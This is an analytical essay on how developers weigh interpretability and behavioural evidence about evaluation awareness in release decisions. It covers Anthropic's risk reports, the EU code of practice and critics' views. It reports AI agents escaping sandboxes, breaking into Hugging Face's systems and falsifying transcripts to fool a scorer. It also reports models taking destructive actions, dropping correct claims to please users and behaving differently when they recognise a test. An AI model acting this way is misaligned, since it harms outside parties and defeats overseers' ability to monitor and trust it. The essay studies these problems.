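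In other cases the researchers did test for a causal effect. They strengthened features that were active when Mythos Preview did something destructive or forbidden. This made destructive actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, where the features seemed to draw the model's attention to the transgression and make it more cautious. For the later Mythos 5, Anthropic again concluded from internal evidence that the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive. A developer can use features like these to find episodes worth reading, but switching them off might make the behaviour worse.

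In Opus 4.8, a feature that Anthropic labelled "not legitimate" was active when the model abandoned a correct claim because a user had pushed back. The example comes from transcripts that Anthropic had already flagged for bad behaviour, and it is given without the number of such transcripts or the feature's activity when the model rightly corrects itself. If the tutoring company wanted to use this feature to detect sycophancy, it couldn't estimate missed cases or false alarms without those figures.

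Anthropic's own use of such features depends less on their labels being accurate. During training, its researchers flag any transcript on which a chosen feature is more active than on 99% of a reference set. A Claude-based system groups and filters the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones. This has uncovered behaviour that the company then corrected. A wrong label wastes some reading time, but reviewers can check it against the transcript.

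### The weight of these findings in release decisions

| Model | Decision | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | General release with enhanced safeguards | Tests of dangerous capabilities, expert judgement, a survey of 16 staff, and a low rate of misaligned behaviour |
| Mythos Preview | Access for selected partners only | Its ability to find and exploit security flaws |
| Opus 4.8 | General release | Less capable than Mythos Preview, with broadly similar behaviour to earlier models |

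All three deployment decisions would probably have been the same without the findings about the models' internals. This is almost certain for Mythos Preview, which was restricted because of its capabilities. The findings are more relevant to the judgement that the models have no dangerous hidden aims, because that judgement relies on audits that a model could in principle recognize. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness and reasoning about graders had only modest effects on behaviour and were "trends worth watching".

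Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) makes a more explicit argument. Its case against sabotage by Opus 4.6 includes the claim that the model can't undermine the alignment assessment (the tests of whether it has harmful aims). Seven kinds of evidence support this claim, including the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, its poor record at covert sabotage in tests, the readability of its written reasoning, and interpretability, which appears under the heading "Exploratory interpretability investigations". The word "exploratory" is appropriate because three of the four awareness directions had little effect. The argument does not depend on these investigations alone. Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low but not negligible".

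The seven kinds of evidence are not fully separate, however. The steering experiments use the automated audits to measure bad behaviour. If the audits miss some form of deception, the steering experiments will miss it too, so the two don't count as independent evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists among the limitations of its argument the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating for alignment risk from very low to low. The company attributed the change to incidents involving its models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations. No finding about a mechanism had led the company to expect these incidents with enough confidence to raise the rating beforehand.

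### Outside criticism of the 5.2 report

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which appeared in November 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations have to apply for Mythos.

The system card for these models contains a new measure of evaluation awareness. An investigating model examines each audit transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tools' readouts connect the awareness to one of the model's concrete choices. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

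These percentages can't be compared with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which came from another method and counted turns. They also leave out what a decision-maker most needs to know, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. If awareness shaped a choice in 43% of audits, the reported results give little indication of whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A judge who sees a plausible connection between a readout and a choice has not shown that the choice would have been different without the awareness. The steering experiments on earlier models had problems, but they were designed to test for that difference.

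In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes how Anthropic turns evidence of any kind into a decision. Mowshowitz calls the risk assessments "a function of vibes" because Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then makes a judgement without first specifying what result would change it. On biological weapons, for instance, Mowshowitz asks what higher score would have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz still thinks the judgements are usually good and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low, but does not agree with the company's conclusion about automated research. The same objection applies to the 43%. Unless Anthropic says in advance what share would make it distrust the audits, a reader can't tell whether 60% would have led to a different decision.

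### An OpenAI incident without internal evidence

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) compared OpenAI's 51-page report on the incident with a 91-page outside review by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and found no mention of activations or interpretability in either. The investigators worked mainly from a message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

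This evidence has a weakness that Anthropic's steering experiments don't have. The agents believed a scorer would read their transcripts and researched ways to alter them. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out better ones it had missed. It also couldn't run the main model again, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, so nobody could patch an activation or even test a reworded prompt.

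OpenAI concluded that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have caught the early activity more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. The third step in the list applies to this behavioural claim as much as to a claim about a circuit. The claim covers one incident, in which the agents wrote down enough of their plans for a monitor to notice. It doesn't extend to agents that plan without writing, or that learn to write their plans in ways the monitor misses.

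OpenAI may not have had an interpretability method that would have worked here. Henry quotes Google DeepMind researchers who wrote in 2025 that most interpretability techniques work poorly on large models acting over long periods in complex environments, which describes this case well. The main model was also a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Still, without evidence from the models' internals, readers of the report have fewer ways to check the agents' own account of what they were doing.

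### Whether behavioural tests are enough

Developers' case for internal evidence is that observing what a model says and does has limits. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that such observation is likely to become less informative. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigators also increasingly need to know why a model did something harmful, which its output may not reveal. Test scores can't distinguish between two models that behave identically in every test, even if one does so only because it recognizes the tests.

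Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that examining a model's internals will settle the matter either. In the 2025 essay on deceptive AI mentioned earlier, he recommends interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Later that year, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now picks specific safety problems and measures whether its methods help with them.

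The two camps agree more than this suggests. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda named Anthropic's experiments on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an important influence. Lindsey's team has made a similar change. It also found a complete account of a model's mechanisms hard to obtain, and now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating activations into text, and is one of the companies with the most experience of such monitors. But Lindsey agrees with the sceptics that these tools aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

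Faghih and colleagues found that the results of behavioural tests also depend on wording, so these tests aren't free of the problems that affect circuits. But they can measure the feared harm directly. An internal measurement becomes relevant to the deployment decision only when someone has shown how it relates to that harm, which usually requires behavioural tests as well.

Henry points out that a model that behaves differently under observation defeats testing, but doesn't obviously defeat a reading of its computations. Such a reading can show the developer that the model treats an audit as a test, which may not be apparent from the transcript. But the activations recorded in that audit then come from a model that recognizes a test, so they don't show what it would do if it believed the situation was real. Steering is so far only a rough way to find out.

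Internal evidence has been more useful for questioning favourable test results than for confirming them. A clear sign in one audit that the model was aware of being tested is a good reason to discount that audit. Finding no such signs in the other audits is weaker evidence, because the verbalizer, the probe and the sparse autoencoder each miss things that one of the others finds.

### What the EU code asks for

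The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, calls for rigorous evaluations whose results others can reproduce and which hold outside the test environment. Developers can choose evaluation methods that suit the model and the risk, and they don't have to explain the model's mechanisms. The chapter also calls for them to minimize the chance that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test. Evidence about evaluation awareness, from either transcripts or activations, is relevant to that goal.

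The code also calls for each developer to explain in a report why a model's risks are acceptable, and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If the justification relied on the Opus 4.8 steering experiment, those conditions would include a change from the tested snapshot to the released model, the use of real tools, and a new evaluation-awareness direction with a much larger effect than the three Anthropic tried.
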